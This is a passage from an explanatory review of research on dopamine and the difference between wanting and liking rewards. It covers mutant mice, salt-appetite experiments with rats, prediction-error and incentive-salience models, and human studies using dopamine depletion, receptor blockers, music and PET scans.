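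Peciña, Cagniard and colleagues (2003), in *Hyperdopaminergic Mutant Mice Have Higher “Wanting” But Not “Liking” for Sweet Rewards*, studied mice with a mutation that raised the dopamine between their neurons by 70%. The mutation left the mice with only 10% of the usual amount of the dopamine transporter, a protein that takes dopamine back into neurons after they release it. Mice that lack the protein entirely are dwarfs, which would have made it hard to compare their eating with that of normal mice.

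The mutant mice ate 21% more chow than normal mice and were about 6% heavier. To measure wanting, the researchers trained both groups to run down a 75-centimetre alley for a sweet breakfast cereal. The mutants left the start box sooner and went more directly to the food. They paused about once per trial, compared with 15 times for normal mice, and turned back about a fifth as often. Excluding the time spent pausing and turning, the two groups ran equally fast, so the mutants' performance wasn't due to greater running ability. Greater curiosity alone doesn't explain it either, since a curious mouse would have stopped to explore more often.

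The mutant mice might have learned faster, though. By the end of training the normal mice reached the food just as quickly, and the paper concludes that extra dopamine helped with both wanting and learning. The transfer test is better evidence for an effect on wanting alone, because the rats had finished learning before they received any amphetamine.

To measure liking, Peciña and colleagues filmed the mice's faces as they drank sugar water of three strengths. They avoided implanting tubes in the mice's mouths because the mutants coped badly with stress. Three had died when the researchers first kept the mice without food for 22 hours at a time. Because the mice drank voluntarily instead, wanting could affect the results, since an eager mouse drinks more often. To limit this, the researchers scored only the five seconds after each bout of drinking and compared first bouts with first bouts,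 second with second, and so on. The mutants did not make more liking reactions than normal mice.

The mice have extra dopamine everywhere it normally occurs, including the front of the accumbens, so a badly placed injection can't easily explain the result. But they have had extra dopamine all their lives, and their brains may have adjusted to it. The amphetamine experiment doesn't have that problem, because the drug acted for about an hour or less in a normal adult brain. Because the two experiments have different weaknesses but agree about liking, together they support the conclusion better than either does alone.

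Some dopamine signals increase wanting and others reduce it. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of how pleasure fails in mental illness, describes animals that produce too many dopamine D2 receptors. These animals are less willing to work for a reward, but their liking reactions are preserved. This is another case in which pursuit changed and liking did not, but it also suggests that the amount of dopamine activity alone does not determine how much an animal wants a reward.

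### Whether dopamine raises wanting or lowers the cost of effort

Some researchers accept that dopamine changes pursuit without changing pleasure, but they don't think it makes rewards more attractive. *Putting desire on a budget*, a review that links dopamine to how animals spend energy, cites work by John Salamone and colleagues showing that changing dopamine does not change which food animals prefer when they can eat freely. If the better food requires work, however, animals with more dopamine will do more to get it. On this account, extra dopamine makes an animal care less about the effort.

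The runway results fit either account, because a mouse that cares less about effort would also run straight to the food. The transfer test is harder to explain by reduced concern about effort alone. Pressing the lever takes the same effort whether the light is on or off, so a rat that minded effort less should have pressed the sugar lever more throughout the session. Amphetamine mainly increased pressing while the light was on, and only on the lever that had produced sugar. With the light off, pressing on that lever rose only slightly, and the increase was not statistically reliable.

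Results with dopamine-blocking drugs support the same conclusion. Wyvell and Berridge discuss work in which Anthony Dickinson and colleagues gave such drugs to rats in a transfer test. The cue no longer increased pressing, but the rats' ordinary rate of pressing stayed the same. Dopamine may well also affect how animals respond to effort, but that can't be all it does.

### From the laboratory to ordinary life

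These experiments show that wanting can increase without an increase in liking, but not how often this happens in animals that haven't been drugged, operated on or bred for the purpose. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a broad review of the brain systems behind emotion and decisions, argues that wanting normally depends on how rewarding something is. It accepts that one can change without the other, but says that at least many such cases involve artificial interference with dopamine, such as addiction to amphetamine or cocaine.

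All the increases in wanting without liking described above came from an electrode, a drug or a mutation. When a rat gets hungry or runs short of salt, it both seeks the food more and enjoys it more. So a learner who watched a healthy, hungry rat cross its cage for food would usually be right to conclude that the rat liked the food.

Artificial changes in dopamine aren't rare. People take amphetamine and cocaine outside laboratories, and doctors prescribe drugs that act on dopamine receptors to patients like the man at the slot machine. Amphetamine also enlarged a response to the light that the rats already had. On days when they received salt water instead of the drug, they still pressed more when the light that had once come before sugar turned on, even though pressing never produced sugar in that session.

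## How a cue acquires its pull

Learning can explain how the light in Wyvell and Berridge's transfer test came to make rats press for sugar, but not why amphetamine strengthened the light's pull, because the rats had no sugar to learn from while the drug was acting.

### Learning from prediction errors

The usual account of how a cue gets its pull comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and machines can learn from rewards. The learning system keeps an estimate, V, of how much reward to expect from each moment onwards. When something happens, it compares the outcome with the estimate. The difference is the reward prediction error:

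error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V(now) is the estimate for the moment now ending, and V(next) is the estimate for the moment now beginning. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The system then adds a fraction of the error to V(now), which moves that estimate closer to what happened.

Suppose a tone sounds at unpredictable times and a sip of sugar water worth 10 follows it. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that γ is 1, the system corrects half of each error, and the value of the time before the tone stays at 0.

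| Trial | Error when the tone sounds | Error when the sugar arrives | Tone's value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 8.75 | 1.25 | 9.4 |
| After many | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The prediction error moves from the sugar to the tone. If the sugar doesn't follow the tone, the error at the time the sugar was expected is 0 − 10, or −10.

In the 1990s, the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues found a similar pattern in dopamine neurons. The neurons respond to the reward at first, but with training the response moves to the cue, until the reward no longer produces one (Heck, Quertemont and Anselme, 2026, *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*). The similarity persuaded many researchers that dopamine carries the prediction error.

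The match is good but imperfect. Some studies cited in *Disentangling the role of NAc D1 and D2 cells in hedonic eating* found dopamine release in the accumbens at both the cue and the reward, even after training. The formula also implies that when several moments separate the cue from the reward, the error would move backwards through them one by one. Dayan (2022) notes in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* that researchers had trouble observing this movement until very recently.

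### Adding the present state

An early attempt to connect prediction errors with incentive salience treated wanting as the learned value V. On that view, a cue's pull can change only as fast as the animal learns. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, proposed instead that the brain works out the pull afresh each time the animal meets the cue. It combines what the animal has learned with a factor, κ (kappa), for the present state of its body and brain:

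pull = κr + γV(next)

In this formula, r is the learned value of the reward directly tied to the cue, and κ does not affect the value of anything expected later. If a cue comes just before the reward and nothing else follows, its pull is κ times the learned value.

If the animal is in the same state as when it learned, κ is 1 and the pull equals the learned value. Hunger or a drug such as amphetamine raises κ above 1, and fullness lowers it below 1. If a sugar cue has a learned value of 10 and amphetamine raises κ to 3, the cue's pull rises to 30, while the rat's liking for the sugar stays at 10. When the drug wears off, the pull returns to 10 without any unlearning, because the learned value never changed.

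Zhang and colleagues describe this using economists' terms for different kinds of value. On amphetamine, the rat's remembered pleasure, expected pleasure and actual pleasure would all be 10, but its choices would reflect a value of 30. An animal or person in this state could pursue a reward harder than its own expectations justified. With ordinary hunger, the actual pleasure would rise too.

The model allows a separate κ for each kind of reward, so hunger mainly strengthens cues for food and thirst mainly strengthens cues for water. Some spillover is possible. Zhang and colleagues mention cocaine users who also become unusually driven towards sex.

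The researchers also tested the model with rats that had learned that one cue, then a second, came before sugar. If the sugar is worth 10 and γ is 0.9, the first cue normally has a value of 9 and the second a value of 10. With κ at 3, the first cue stays at 9, because the sugar is still a step away, while the second rises to 30. A drug that increases wanting should therefore mainly strengthen the cue closest to the reward. Under the prediction-error account, it should mainly strengthen the first cue, which first signals that sugar is coming.

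The researchers recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum of rats. Some rats had earlier received repeated large doses of amphetamine, and were tested with and without a fresh dose. The earlier doses and the fresh dose each increased the neurons' response to the second cue, and their effects added together. The rats also poked their noses into the sugar dish more during the second cue than the first. The result fits the model, but treating it as a measure of wanting assumes that the neurons respond most to whichever event has the most incentive salience.

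### A cue for disgusting salt

A striking test of κ used a cue that rats had learned to avoid. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) fitted 12 rats with the mouth tubes used in taste reactivity tests. (This is Mike Robinson, not Terry Robinson, who developed the theory with Berridge.) A metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then a pump sent a pulse of water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before sugar water, and a third lever was followed by neither.

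The rats learned to nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall. After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone that together produce a strong appetite for salt by the next day. The rats had never been short of salt before. The researchers then presented the levers without any liquid.

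The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, even though they had only ever found the salt water disgusting. Within seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling the lever, and they pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third lever.

The lever attracted the rats before they had tasted the salt water in their new state. If its pull were only a stored value, they would have had to taste the water, find it pleasant, and revise the value over several trials. Tasting it later that day did not increase the lever's pull. Several days after the rats had recovered their normal salt levels, the lever lost much of its attraction, although they had not tasted the salt water again.

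The experiment shows that a cue can become wanted without any history of reward. It does not show wanting without liking. When the salt water arrived, the rats' liking reactions were 40 times as frequent as before, and over 80% of the rats had already made some liking reactions to the lever itself. In this case, the cue's new pull also matched what the rats needed.

Rats don't always adjust so quickly. Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with earlier experiments in which rats had learned to perform an action that produced salt. When those rats first became short of salt, they did not work harder for it until they had tasted it in that state. Robinson and Berridge think their own rats adjusted faster because they had a distinct cue to be drawn to. Learning from the sugar lever that a lever could be attractive might also have helped, but it did not make the third lever attractive.

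The researchers looked for a mechanism by staining other rats' brains for Fos, a marker of recent neural activity. The salt cue and the salt shortage together increased Fos in the ventral tegmental area, the accumbens and the ventral pallidum. In most of these areas, the shortage alone had a smaller effect. Fos staining can locate active neurons, but it can't establish that dopamine caused the change in behaviour. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the activity of dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area fell below its usual level when rats that weren't short of salt tasted it. In salt-depleted rats, the same taste produced larger peaks than sugar had. Bodily need therefore affects these neurons, at least during tasting.

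### How a negative value becomes positive

Multiplying by κ cannot explain the salt result, because κ is always positive in Zhang and colleagues' model and so cannot make a negative value positive. If the salt cue has a learned value of −10 and κ is 3, the pull is −30, so the depleted rats should have avoided the lever more strongly than before. A κ near zero would bring the pull close to zero but never above it.

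A negative κ would reverse the sign of a reward's value, but it would also reverse the ranking of similar rewards. Suppose mild salt water is worth −2 and very strong salt water −10. If κ is −1, these values become 2 and 10, so a salt-depleted rat should prefer the very strong solution. Depleted rats still prefer the milder one, according to *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models* (Smith and Read, 2018).

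Zhang and colleagues therefore use a second rule for values that cross zero, in which they add the logarithm of κ instead of multiplying by κ:

pull = r + log κ + γV(next)

In an unchanged state, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the pull equals the learned value. If a strong salt solution has a learned value of −1.3 and κ rises to 5, adding the logarithm of κ, about 1.6, raises the pull to 0.3. The same change raises the pull of a milder solution from −0.3 to 1.3, so the milder solution still has the stronger pull.

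This works, but the model now needs two rules, and a researcher has to know whether the value will cross zero before choosing between them. Smith and Read show that multiplication is enough if salt water has two separate attributes, each with its own bodily need. It supplies salt, which is good for a rat that lacks it, but strong salt water can also put too much salt in the blood. In their example, the weight on that risk stays at 2 while the need for salt changes.

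| Solution | Salt supplied | Risk | Total when salt need is 1 | Total when salt need is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Strong | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

For the strong solution, the total goes from 1 × 1.0 − 2 × 1.0 = −1.0 to 3 × 1.0 − 2 × 1.0 = 1.0. The cue becomes attractive because the rat now gives more weight to an attribute that was always positive. Smith and Read suggest that the rat does this by imagining the taste again when it meets the cue.

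If the need for salt rises above 4, however, Smith and Read's model predicts that the rat will prefer the strong solution, which experiments have not shown. They reply that the body probably can't reach such levels of need. They also chose the numbers to show that one rule could work, not to estimate how much weight rats give each attribute. Their explanation is still the better one because it uses the same rule in every case and gives a reason for the change of sign.

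The salt result therefore counts against a learning system that keeps only one number for each cue, but not against one that stores what the cue leads to and re-evaluates that outcome in the present. Robinson and Berridge accept that the rats needed to remember saltiness, but stress that they could not have remembered salt as good.

### Approaching the cue itself

The rats that nibbled the sugar lever were sign-tracking, which means approaching a cue as if it were a reward. In the usual test, a lever appears for a few seconds and then food drops into a dish, whatever the rat does. Some rats, called sign-trackers, go to the lever and sniff, press or bite it. Others, called goal-trackers, go to the dish and wait. A third group switches between the two.

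A sign-tracker gnaws on a metal lever even though the lever gives it nothing and the food would come anyway. A learner who watched it might wrongly conclude that it valued the metal.

Heck and colleagues report that sign-trackers and goal-trackers learn the connection between lever and food equally well. The dopamine response moves from the food to the lever in sign-trackers, as expected under the prediction-error account, but not in goal-trackers. Blocking dopamine receptors, or using light to silence dopamine neurons while the lever is extended, prevents rats from acquiring sign-tracking but leaves goal-tracking intact.

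This supports the link between dopamine and a cue's pull. It also shows that animals can respond usefully to a cue without that pull. A goal-tracker's trip to the dish is pursuit, but it seems to depend much less on mesolimbic dopamine.

Sign-trackers also keep approaching the lever after the food becomes less palatable or stops coming, while goal-trackers adjust more readily. The κ model does not easily explain this, because it predicts that a cue's pull will fall as soon as the reward loses its appeal to the animal. In the salt experiment, the pull did change at once in rats of both types. The model could account for the sign-trackers' persistence if κ sometimes fails to track a loss of appeal, but it has no rule for when that should happen.

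People show something similar in where they look. In one kind of task, a picture at the top of a screen predicts that a coin will appear elsewhere. Some people look longer at the picture, and others at the place where the coin will appear. In another, people search a display for a target, and they take longer when the display also includes an item that predicts a large reward than when it includes one that predicts a small reward. Researchers call this attentional capture.

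Heck and colleagues found no agreement on the best way to measure sign-tracking in people. Looking at something is weaker evidence of wanting it than working for it, since people also look at things to get information. But looking and wanting are related in at least some cases. In their 30-year review, Robinson and Berridge cite evidence that, among people with alcohol use disorder, stronger craving is associated with paying more attention to alcohol cues.

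### What dopamine signals

If dopamine carries only a prediction error, it affects wanting only through learning. Goal-trackers are a problem for the simplest form of this view because they learned about the lever without the usual shift in dopamine. Defenders of the view can reply that goal-trackers learn differently, by predicting which event comes next instead of how good it will be. Several models now combine the prediction-error and incentive-salience theories. In these models, dopamine errors give cues their incentive salience in animals that learn by predicting how good an outcome will be.

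Dopamine also responds to events that involve no reward. Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues (2022) found in *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition* that new, neutral cues evoke dopamine release in mice and that the response fades as the cues repeat. The formula gives a prediction error of zero for such a cue, because no reward comes before or after it.

Other findings do not fit easily with incentive salience. Berridge and Robinson concluded in 1998 that dopamine does not mediate reward learning, but *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning* (Seitz, Hoang and colleagues, 2022) reports that some learning needs it. The researchers presented a cue after a reward instead of before it, and the animals learned associations between the two. When the researchers inhibited dopamine neurons at the switch from reward to cue,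 the animals did not form these associations. Seitz and colleagues conclude that dopamine errors are a general teaching signal and do not represent value. Mice without dopamine can still learn where food is in a maze, so dopamine probably contributes to some kinds of learning and not others.

Another proposal is that dopamine release reflects how worthwhile it is to work at a given moment. Release in the accumbens can rise and fall with an animal's expectation of reward even when the firing of midbrain dopamine neurons doesn't change. Brief bursts of firing might therefore drive learning, while local control of release affects motivation. Dopamine also sometimes rises steadily as a reward approaches, which could reflect the reward's growing value. However, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, observed these ramps only when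 the gaps between trials were short compared with the trials themselves. A signal that tracked only the value of an approaching reward should not depend on those gaps.

On the prediction-error account, animals learn prospectively, by estimating how much reward follows a cue. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) propose a more radical alternative, in which animals learn retrospectively, by working out which earlier events are likely to have caused a reward. On their account, dopamine signals that an event has a meaningful causal link to others and is worth learning about.

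The two accounts differ over how practice should affect learning. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that, across many conditions in mice, the rate of learning per pairing of a cue and a reward is proportional to the time between rewards. If one mouse gets 60 pairings in an hour and another gets 10, the second would learn six times as much from each pairing, and both would learn the same amount in total. If each pairing taught a fixed amount, the first mouse would learn much more. The result is strong evidence against models in which only the number of pairings matters, and a retrospective model explains it.

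In *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024) also treat time as central, but they find that behaviour depends on how much a cue reduces uncertainty about when a reward will come, and that dopamine release reflects this. A tone ten seconds before food is more informative when food comes every ten minutes than when it comes every twenty seconds.

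In *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies*, Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2023) taught rats that each of two cues predicted a different food, then also gave one of the foods without any cue. The rats approached less in response to the cue for that food. Retrospective learning would produce this result, since the cue no longer comes before every delivery of the food. A system that predicts only total reward explains it less easily, because free food should make both cues less informative. But a system that keeps separate predictions for each food could also explain it, so the experiment does not show whether the rats learned by looking forwards or backwards.

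Qian and colleagues tested that question and found that free rewards weaken a cue more when they are unsignalled than when another cue signals them. They argued that this favours prospective learning. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* suggests in reply that animals may group cues that lead to the same reward. If so, each signalled reward would still follow a cue from the same group, which would help preserve the original association. This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the result was known and needs its own test.

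These disputes are mostly about how a cue gets its learned value. The κ model could use the value from any of these learning rules, because its distinctive claim is about what happens when the animal meets the cue again. Amphetamine's effect on trained rats is the most direct evidence that dopamine can change the cue's pull at that point.

### Liking as an early estimate

If wanting determines what an animal pursues, it is not obvious why the brain also produces liking. Dayan suggests that liking helps animals learn when the benefits of an action are delayed. An animal needs food for its nutrients, but the brain receives signals about them from the gut only much later. By then the animal has done many other things, so it is hard to learn which action led to the nutrients. Taste lets the brain estimate the food's value immediately and correct the estimate when the gut's signals arrive.

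In his model, liking adds a term to the prediction error:

error = r + [φ(next) − φ(now)] + V(next) − V(now)

Here φ (phi) is the estimate of how much good is still to come, and pleasure corresponds to a rise in φ. (This version leaves out the discount γ.) Suppose a sweet taste raises φ from 0 to 1. The error is +1 at once, so the animal can start learning to return to where it found the food. When the gut later signals a nutritional value of 1, φ falls back to 0 and the two changes cancel. Without nutrients, only the fall would remain, and over repeated meals it would undo what the animal had learned from the taste. Dayan compares liking to a loan that the slower system has to repay.

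Dayan simulated three flavours. The first was sweet but not nutritious, and its learned value rose quickly and then fell to nothing. The second was nutritious but not sweet, and it gained value slowly but ended highest. The third was moderately sweet and equally nutritious, and it reached the right value quickly and stayed there. As far as he knew, nobody had run this experiment with animals, so these are predictions.

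There is evidence for the division between mouth and gut, however. Experimenters can let an animal lick one liquid while they deliver another straight to its stomach. The nutrients in the stomach strongly affect which flavours the animal later seeks, but have far less effect on how much it likes them. Dopamine release in part of the striatum was also the same for sugar and for a sweetener without calories, as Dayan's model predicts if taste feeds into the error. This is compatible with the finding that dopamine does not produce liking, because in the model liking influences dopamine.

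Timing is a weak point. The guess should stay high until signals arrive from the gut, but researchers don't know whether the brain's liking systems can sustain their own signal for that long, or how the animal would remember which food caused the gut signals.

Dayan's account suggests that wanting without liking is not always a mistake. An animal that seeks out a dull but nourishing food may be responding to better information than taste provides, and for food the slower signal from the gut is usually more reliable. That signal can still fail. Fructose is useful to the body and can taste sweeter than glucose, but it apparently produces little of the gut signal that makes an animal come back for more.

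## Whether the separation holds in people

People can rate their own pleasure, so researchers don't have to infer it from mouth movements, as they do with rats. Several teams have changed dopamine or opioid signals in volunteers and recorded both how hard they pursued a reward and how much they enjoyed it. Many of the results agree with those in rats, but they are weaker, and some count against the theory. Part of the difficulty is that pleasure ratings may also reflect other things.

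### What a rating measures

Suppose a researcher shows a woman a photograph of a cake and asks how pleasant it would be to eat a slice. Her answer reports expected pleasure, not liking, because she hasn't tasted the cake. Expected pleasure also differs from wanting, since someone can expect to enjoy a concert and still feel no urge to go.

Several standard questionnaires ask for forecasts of this kind. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* describes one in which people agree or disagree with statements such as "I would enjoy my favorite television or radio program". In another, people imagine a sunset and rate how much pleasure they would get from watching it. A third, designed to separate wanting from liking in drug users, still measures liking by asking how pleasant the drug, food or sex would be. This matters in depression because some patients may enjoy a pleasant thing normally while they have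 it, yet give low ratings when they look back on it or ahead to it.

Researchers also disagree about what to call the same measurement. Remco Havermans complained in 2011 that one paper on food would say a task measured wanting and another would say it measured liking. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Processing under Chronic Pain from the Perspective of “Liking” and “Wanting”*, count rodents' drinking of sugar water as liking and their daily intake of food and water as wanting, though both depend on how much the animal chooses to swallow. They also cite an argument by Eva Pool and colleagues (2016) that experimental designs taken from animal research do not separate wanting from liking in people.

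Even a rating that someone gives with the food in their mouth can reflect wanting as well as liking. A man who badly wants another spoonful may call the last one delicious because he wants more. Asking for the rating may also change the experience. Berridge cites evidence that paying close attention to a pleasure can weaken it.

A good experiment gives people a real reward and asks them to rate their pleasure while they are having it. It measures wanting by what they do, such as how hard they work or how they respond to a cue. If a drug changes the behaviour but not the rating, contamination between the two measures is an unlikely explanation, because it would change both. Contamination is a much more serious worry when both change.

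### Lowering dopamine through diet

The body makes dopamine from two amino acids, phenylalanine and tyrosine, which people get from protein. Researchers can lower dopamine for a few hours by having a volunteer eat little protein for a day, fast overnight, and then drink a mixture of amino acids that lacks these two. On another day, the volunteer drinks a mixture that includes them. Brain scans show that the depleting drink reduces how much dopamine amphetamine releases.

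Fourteen healthy men took amphetamine by mouth on three days, each time four hours after drinking one of these mixtures. They drank the complete mixture on one day, the depleting one on another, and the depleting one with L-dopa, to make up the shortfall, on another. Amphetamine raised their ratings of euphoria, rush and liking for the drug by about the same amount on all three days.

The men also learned, by trial and error, which two-digit numbers called for a button press. In some rounds a correct press won ten cents, and in others it avoided a loss of ten cents. After the depleting drink they pressed for more of the wrong numbers, but only in rounds where they could win money. L-dopa prevented these extra errors.

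Amphetamine raised the ratings, which shows that they could change, so it is informative that depletion did not change them. The evidence about wanting is less clear. On one scale the men rated whether they would like the drug again, and depletion did not lower those ratings either. The extra errors suggest that the men responded less selectively to cues for reward. If they had simply wanted the money less, they should have pressed less often.

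The separation is clearer with cocaine. In cocaine users, the dopamine-depleting drink reduced the craving that cocaine and its cues produced, but it did not reduce how much the drug lifted mood at any dose across a fivefold range. If the euphoria ratings had mostly reflected desire, they should have fallen along with the craving. Pimozide, the drug that Wise gave his rats, had already failed to block amphetamine's euphoria in healthy volunteers. Part of a high may still depend on dopamine, because depletion moderately reduced the "buzz" from injected methamphetamine, though it left mood unchanged.

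*The role of dopamine in alcohol self-administration in humans* (2008) measured how hard 16 men with varied drinking histories would work for alcohol, with each unit requiring more work than the one before. The men earned less alcohol after the tyrosine-depleting drink. L-dopa did not reverse the effect, just as it had failed to restore craving in the cocaine experiment. The body uses tyrosine to make noradrenaline as well as dopamine, so a loss of dopamine may not fully explain why the men earned less.

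*Dopamine in the Brain* describes a similar test that Marco Leyton's group ran with 47 smokers who had gone without cigarettes. Some had smoked no more than five a day for less than a year, some had smoked that amount for at least three years, and others had smoked ten or more a day for at least five years. According to *Acute phenylalanine/tyrosine depletion reduces motivation to smoke cigarettes* (2011), after depletion all three groups worked less for cigarettes containing nicotine.

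But other experiments with smokers point the opposite way. Munafò, Mannie and colleagues, in *Effects of acute tyrosine depletion on subjective craving and selective processing*, told smokers not to smoke for 12 hours and found some evidence that depletion increased craving among the men. In another experiment, daily smokers had a cigarette every hour to prevent withdrawal. Depletion increased their demand for cigarettes, although it reduced the attention they paid to words about smoking and did not change their craving. They may have been making up for cigarettes that had less effect, but that is only a guess, and it doesn't explain why Leyton's smokers worked less.

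Depletion does not always change behaviour. In one food experiment, it affected neither how much volunteers liked the food nor what they would pay for it. *Dietary Tyrosine/Phenylalanine Depletion Effects on Behavioral and Brain Signatures* reports that it reduced the spread of brain activity while healthy volunteers anticipated a reward, but did not change their behaviour. The researchers suggest that a healthy brain has enough spare capacity to compensate. The depletion drink is a very mild treatment compared with the toxin that Berridge and Robinson gave their rats, so an unchanged pleasure rating shows only that pleasure survives a modest loss of dopamine.

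### Blocking dopamine and opioid receptors

The human experiment most like the animal work compares a dopamine blocker with an opioid blocker. In *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020) gave each of 131 healthy volunteers 400 mg of amisulpride (which blocks D2 and D3 dopamine receptors), 50 mg of naltrexone (which blocks opioid receptors), or a placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who had taken which treatment.

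The rewards were sips of sweet milk with different amounts of chocolate flavour, and gentle strokes on the forearm at different speeds. Each volunteer ranked them beforehand. In the main task, a screen showed whether the volunteer could win their favourite or second favourite. The volunteer rated how much they wanted it, then squeezed a handgrip. Squeezing harder improved their chance of getting it instead of their least favourite. They then received a reward and rated how much they liked it. Throughout, electrodes on the face recorded tiny movements of the muscles used in frowning and smiling.

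Neither drug changed the ratings of wanting or liking. They did affect some of what the volunteers did with their hands and faces:

| Measure | Placebo | Amisulpride | Naltrexone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effort for milk | 80.2 | 75.0 | 73.5 |
| Average effort for touch | 76.1 | 78.3 | 73.8 |
| Slope of smiling-muscle activity against liking | 5.7 | 0.6 | −7.9 |

Both drugs reduced effort for milk and increased frowning while volunteers waited for it. The differences in effort for touch were not reliable. The reduced effort for milk fits the theory, because opioids also raise pursuit in rats. Wanting ratings did not change, which suggests that asking people how much they want something is a poor way to detect a change in how strongly it motivates them.

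The last row of the table concerns pleasure. On placebo, volunteers smiled more the more they liked a reward. On naltrexone, the relation reversed. This seems to support incentive salience theory, which predicts that blocking opioids will reduce signs of liking and that blocking dopamine won't. But the result missed the usual significance threshold after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.09). The amisulpride group's slope also fell between the other two and did not differ significantly from either. A further analysis by Korb and colleagues supported a difference between naltrexone and placebo, but it doesn't establish that naltrexone differs from amisulpride, which a separation between dopamine and opioids requires.

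The effect of the amisulpride dose is also uncertain. At 50 to 300 mg, the drug can increase dopamine signalling by blocking the receptors that neurons use to limit their own dopamine release. At 400 mg and above it reduces signalling, and the volunteers took a dose at the edge of that range. The drop in effort suggests that the drug did reduce their dopamine signalling.

Two related experiments don't strengthen the case. In *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity*, amisulpride did not significantly change wanting and naltrexone did not significantly change liking. The researchers had not measured either one before giving the drugs, so differences between the groups could have hidden an effect. In *Opioid-blunted cortisol response to stress is associated with increased negative mood*, morphine did not significantly change the force people exerted for pleasant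 touch or their facial muscle activity.

Other work that Korb and colleagues cite links opioids to pleasure in people. The opioid blocker naloxone lowered the pleasure men reported from erotic pictures. A drug that activates opioid receptors made volunteers like the most attractive faces more and work harder to keep looking at them. The evidence that opioids amplify liking in people is therefore mixed, and several opioid drugs also changed pursuit.

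Parkinson's disease removes far more dopamine than a drink or a single pill can block, yet patients still rate sweet tastes and milkshakes about as pleasant as healthy people do. Patients taste what they are rating, so these ratings are better evidence of liking than questionnaire answers. Questionnaire studies do report anhedonia in some patients, but that may be partly because they ask about imagined pleasures or interest in activities. Normal taste ratings still don't prove that liking can survive without mesolimbic dopamine, because the disease damages the substantia nigra more than the fibres that run from the ventral tegmental area to the accumbens.

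### Evidence that dopamine contributes to pleasure

Music provides the most direct evidence against a strict separation. In 2019, Laura Ferreri and colleagues reported that levodopa (L-dopa) increased people's pleasure from music and that risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors, reduced it. The drugs also changed how motivated people were by the music. *Ventral tegmental area dopaminergic action in music therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder*, a review, takes the result as a sign that dopamine has a causal role in musical pleasure.

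Both pleasure and motivation changed, so one measure may have contaminated the other. For example, someone who feels more drawn to a song may rate it as more enjoyable. Wanting and liking are also unusually hard to separate in time with music, because part of the enjoyment of a phrase comes from waiting for the next one. The same review describes brain scans in which dopamine release in the caudate, part of the dorsal striatum, was more involved in anticipation, and release in the accumbens was more involved in listening.

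Some of the evidence comes from bodily reactions and brain scans rather than ratings. *Biological principles for music and mental health* reports that the chills people sometimes get from music coincide with surges of dopamine in the accumbens. Chills are a bodily sign of a strong reaction, much as paw licking is in rats, although nobody has shown that they measure pleasure alone. *Music engages the phasic dopaminergic D1-receptor system in humans* (Fritz, Girbardt and colleagues, 2026), a scanning study, extends the evidence to D1 receptors. Scans can't show that dopamine causes the pleasure, so the evidence that it does comes mainly from Ferreri's experiment. That experiment leaves open the possibility that dopamine adds to some human pleasures even though it doesn't make sugar taste better to a rat.

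Nora Volkow's group in 1999 and Wayne Drevets's group in 2001 found that people whose brains released more dopamine after a stimulant tended to report a stronger high or more euphoria. Both groups measured dopamine release with positron emission tomography (PET) after injecting raclopride, a weakly radioactive substance that binds to dopamine receptors. Dopamine competes for the same receptors, so a drop in raclopride binding means that the brain has released more dopamine.

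Other scans connect the release with craving, however, so a rating of euphoria might partly reflect desire. How much it does also depends on how researchers define a high. In *Effects of perceived cocaine availability on subjective and objective responses*, cocaine users rated their "high" as a mixture of well-being, self-confidence and sociability, and rated craving separately, based on what they would do to get more of the drug. A person can feel confident and sociable without wanting another dose, so desire can't account for every part of such a rating.

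The more serious problem is that the scans are correlational. A person whose brain receives more of the drug will release more dopamine, but will also have larger changes in other brain chemicals, and any of these could produce the euphoria. The depletion experiments reduced the dopamine response, and euphoria did not fall with it. But the reduction was only partial, so the remaining dopamine could still have contributed.

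Scans of people drinking milkshakes show how hard it is to detect the dopamine that ordinary food releases. Darcey, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable*, scanned 50 adults after an overnight fast and again after a vanilla milkshake high in fat and sugar. On average, raclopride binding, which falls when dopamine is released, did not change, and the journal version (2025) reports the same result. Stimulants usually lower binding by about 10 to 20%. Nicotine lowers it by only about 5%, less than the roughly 6% difference between repeated scans of the same person. The milkshake could therefore have released some dopamine without the scanner detecting it.

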